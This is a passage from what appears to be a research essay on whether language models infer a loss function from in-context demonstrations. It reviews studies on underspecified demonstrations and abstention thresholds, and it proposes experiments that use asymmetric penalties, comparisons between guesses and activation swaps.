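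The main confound is that a model might learn from the demonstrations using a fixed loss and apply the penalty only when it chooses an answer. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (2012) recommends that engineers do something similar by adapting a trained model to each new cost instead of retraining it. A language model could estimate how likely each outcome is in the same way for every objective, then answer 6, 8 or 16 to suit the one in the prompt. Behavior alone can't distinguish this from a model that uses the new loss throughout.

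### Demonstrations that fit two rules

An experiment can also leave the objective ambiguous and test which one the model follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used 16 demonstrations that fit two rules equally well. In one case, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows which rule it is following.

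They tested two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both strongly preferred sentiment. On tasks that compared two texts, davinci tended to prefer shallow rules, such as whether the texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the standard task for the dataset. The researchers then tried to steer the models toward the less standard rule. The table shows how often the models followed it, averaged over datasets and rules.

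| Change to the prompt | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the rule's categories | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction to use the rule | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| An explanation after each demonstration | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the demonstrations fit only this rule | 65.5 | 51.6 |

New label words affected text-davinci-002 slightly more than eight decisive demonstrations did, although the new words did not change how the texts were grouped. A learner that only fitted the input-label pairs would have responded to the demonstrations but not to the label words.

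The weak effect of the decisive demonstrations is also a problem for the simplest Bayesian form of task inference. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier example with flipped labels, eight decisive demonstrations favor the intended rule by about 43 million to 1, which should overcome almost any prior. Text-davinci-002 could distinguish government documents from fiction, since label words raised its use of that rule from 28.7% to 95.5%, yet decisive demonstrations raised it only to 66.0%. An inability to compute the feature therefore can't explain the weak effect in this case, though it might for other features, such as shared words.

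These models are old, and newer ones may weigh demonstrations differently. A bigger problem is that the test hardly separates inferred objectives from task inference. A model could use the label words "government" and "fiction" to infer what the user wants, or the words could trigger a classification task it has already learned.

In numerical prediction, many curves always fit a few points. Akata and colleagues measured how probable their models' predictions were under different priors, and found them most probable under priors that favor jagged curves. That doesn't establish that the models prefer jagged curves, because Gaussian-process regression that assumed smooth curves gave the same pattern. Jagged priors spread their probability widely, so many predictions look plausible under them. Further training on smooth curves shifted the models' predictions toward smooth priors. So training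 can change how a model chooses among curves that fit, but the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt can.

Another proposed experiment would apply the test to the loss form, using demonstrations in which the mean, median and midpoint of each list coincide. The demonstrations might be 1, 2, 3 → 2 and 4, 6, 8 → 6, followed by the list 1, 2, 9. A model that minimizes squared error should answer with the mean, 4. If the prompt adds a sentence saying that every unit of error counts equally, the best answer is the median, 2. If the sentence says that only the largest miss counts, the best answer is the midpoint, 5. If the model's answer changed with this sentence, that would count against a fixed squared-error objective. If it never changed, that would count against an inferred objective. Task inference could explain either result, since a model may have learned all three calculations and may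 or may not connect them with the sentence. Only a criterion without a familiar calculation could provide evidence against task inference.

### Carrying a criterion over to a new kind of output

Someone who knows what makes a guess good can compare two bad guesses, which they may not be able to do if they have only memorized how to calculate the best one. A possible experiment would test whether a model can make this comparison. The demonstrations would pair lists of outcomes with the best guess when overshooting is penalized three times as heavily as undershooting, but the prompt wouldn't state the penalty. The model would then see a new list (10, 20, 22, 24 and 100) and choose between two guesses instead of producing one.

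The best guess for this list is 20, with a total loss of 116. A guess of 12 has a loss of 124 and a guess of 26 has a loss of 158, so 12 is better even though 26 is closer to 20. A model that had only learned to prefer low numbers would also choose 12, so a second question offers 2 and 26. A guess of 2 has a loss of 166, so 26 is the better choice.

| How the model chooses | 12 or 26 | 2 or 26 |
|---|---|---|
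| By the penalty behind the demonstrations | 12 | 26 |
| By closeness to the guess that the learned mapping gives | 26 | 26 |
| By squared error | 26 | 26 |
| By preferring low numbers | 12 | 2 |

If the model consistently chose 12 and then 26 over many such lists, that would count against both a fixed squared-error objective and a stored mapping. If it chose 26 both times, that would count against an inferred objective, but only if the model had produced correct guesses for new lists and could compare guesses when told the penalty. The main confound is that many penalties lead to similar guesses, so the demonstrations have to include enough varied lists to identify the penalty.

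Existing results on transfer are discouraging, although the prompts stated the rule instead of leaving the model to infer it. In one of Moon's tests, the prompt gave the probability that an answer was right, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. When the same models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. The model that Moon trained at two thresholds also failed to transfer what it had learned when the prompt expressed the rule as penalty points. It answered 32 to 42% of questions and didn't become more cautious as the penalty grew.

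A defender of the inferred-objective account can reply that a model must estimate its confidence to judge its own answers, unless it is given a probability. Choosing between guesses for a list avoids this problem because the prompt contains all the information needed.

### Swapping the objective inside the network

Another proposed experiment would test whether a model represents its objective separately from the data. One could run the model on the 0-to-100 problem with overshooting penalized three times as heavily as undershooting, record its activations where the prompt states the penalties, and copy them into a run with the penalties reversed. If those activations carry the objective, the answer in the second run should fall from 75 to 25.

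The answer would fall in the same way if the copied activations just contained the number 25. The second run should therefore use a different range, such as 200 to 400, with a best guess of 350. The model should then output 25 if the activations carry only the earlier answer, and 250 if they carry the penalty. A vector that only pushed answers downward might produce 250 once, but it wouldn't give the right answer across many ranges.

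An answer of 250 could still come from a copied mapping, "go a quarter of the way up the range". This is the most serious confound, because experiments with function vectors have already shown that copying activations can transfer a task from one prompt to another. Researchers therefore need to combine the swap with the choice between guesses. After they replace a symmetric penalty with the threefold one, the model should switch from 26 to 12 in the first question and keep choosing 26 in the second. Researchers could also adjust the representation to encode a penalty ratio they had not used to find it. If overshooting is penalized seven times as heavily as undershooting, the best guess from 0 to 100 is 12.5, which a model with only two stored branches would not be expected to produce.

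Success on all of these would be strong evidence against both a fixed objective for the whole model and a collection of separate mappings. If a swap changed the calculated guess but not the choice between guesses, the representation would encode a mapping. Failure to find any representation would count against inferred objectives, but less strongly, since the model might spread the information over many layers or combine it with the data early on.

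A successful swap would also help show whether the penalty affects learning or only the final answer. In the example with skewed noise, researchers could look for the layer at which the model begins to favor 16 over 8. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a draft blog post, describes a suitable measurement, which compares the probabilities that Llama-3-8B assigns, at each layer, to the predictions of two standard regression methods. The clearest changes came around layers 27 to 31, near the end of the network. The prompt asked only for a "best estimate" and named no penalty, so the method has yet to be applied to a change of objective.

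A late change wouldn't by itself show that the penalty acts only on the final answer, because a model may determine its loss early and produce the resulting prediction late. Researchers would have to make the swap at different depths. If the swap worked just as well after the model had processed the demonstrations, the model would probably be learning in a fixed way and adapting only its answer. If it worked only before or during that processing, the objective would be affecting how the model learns.
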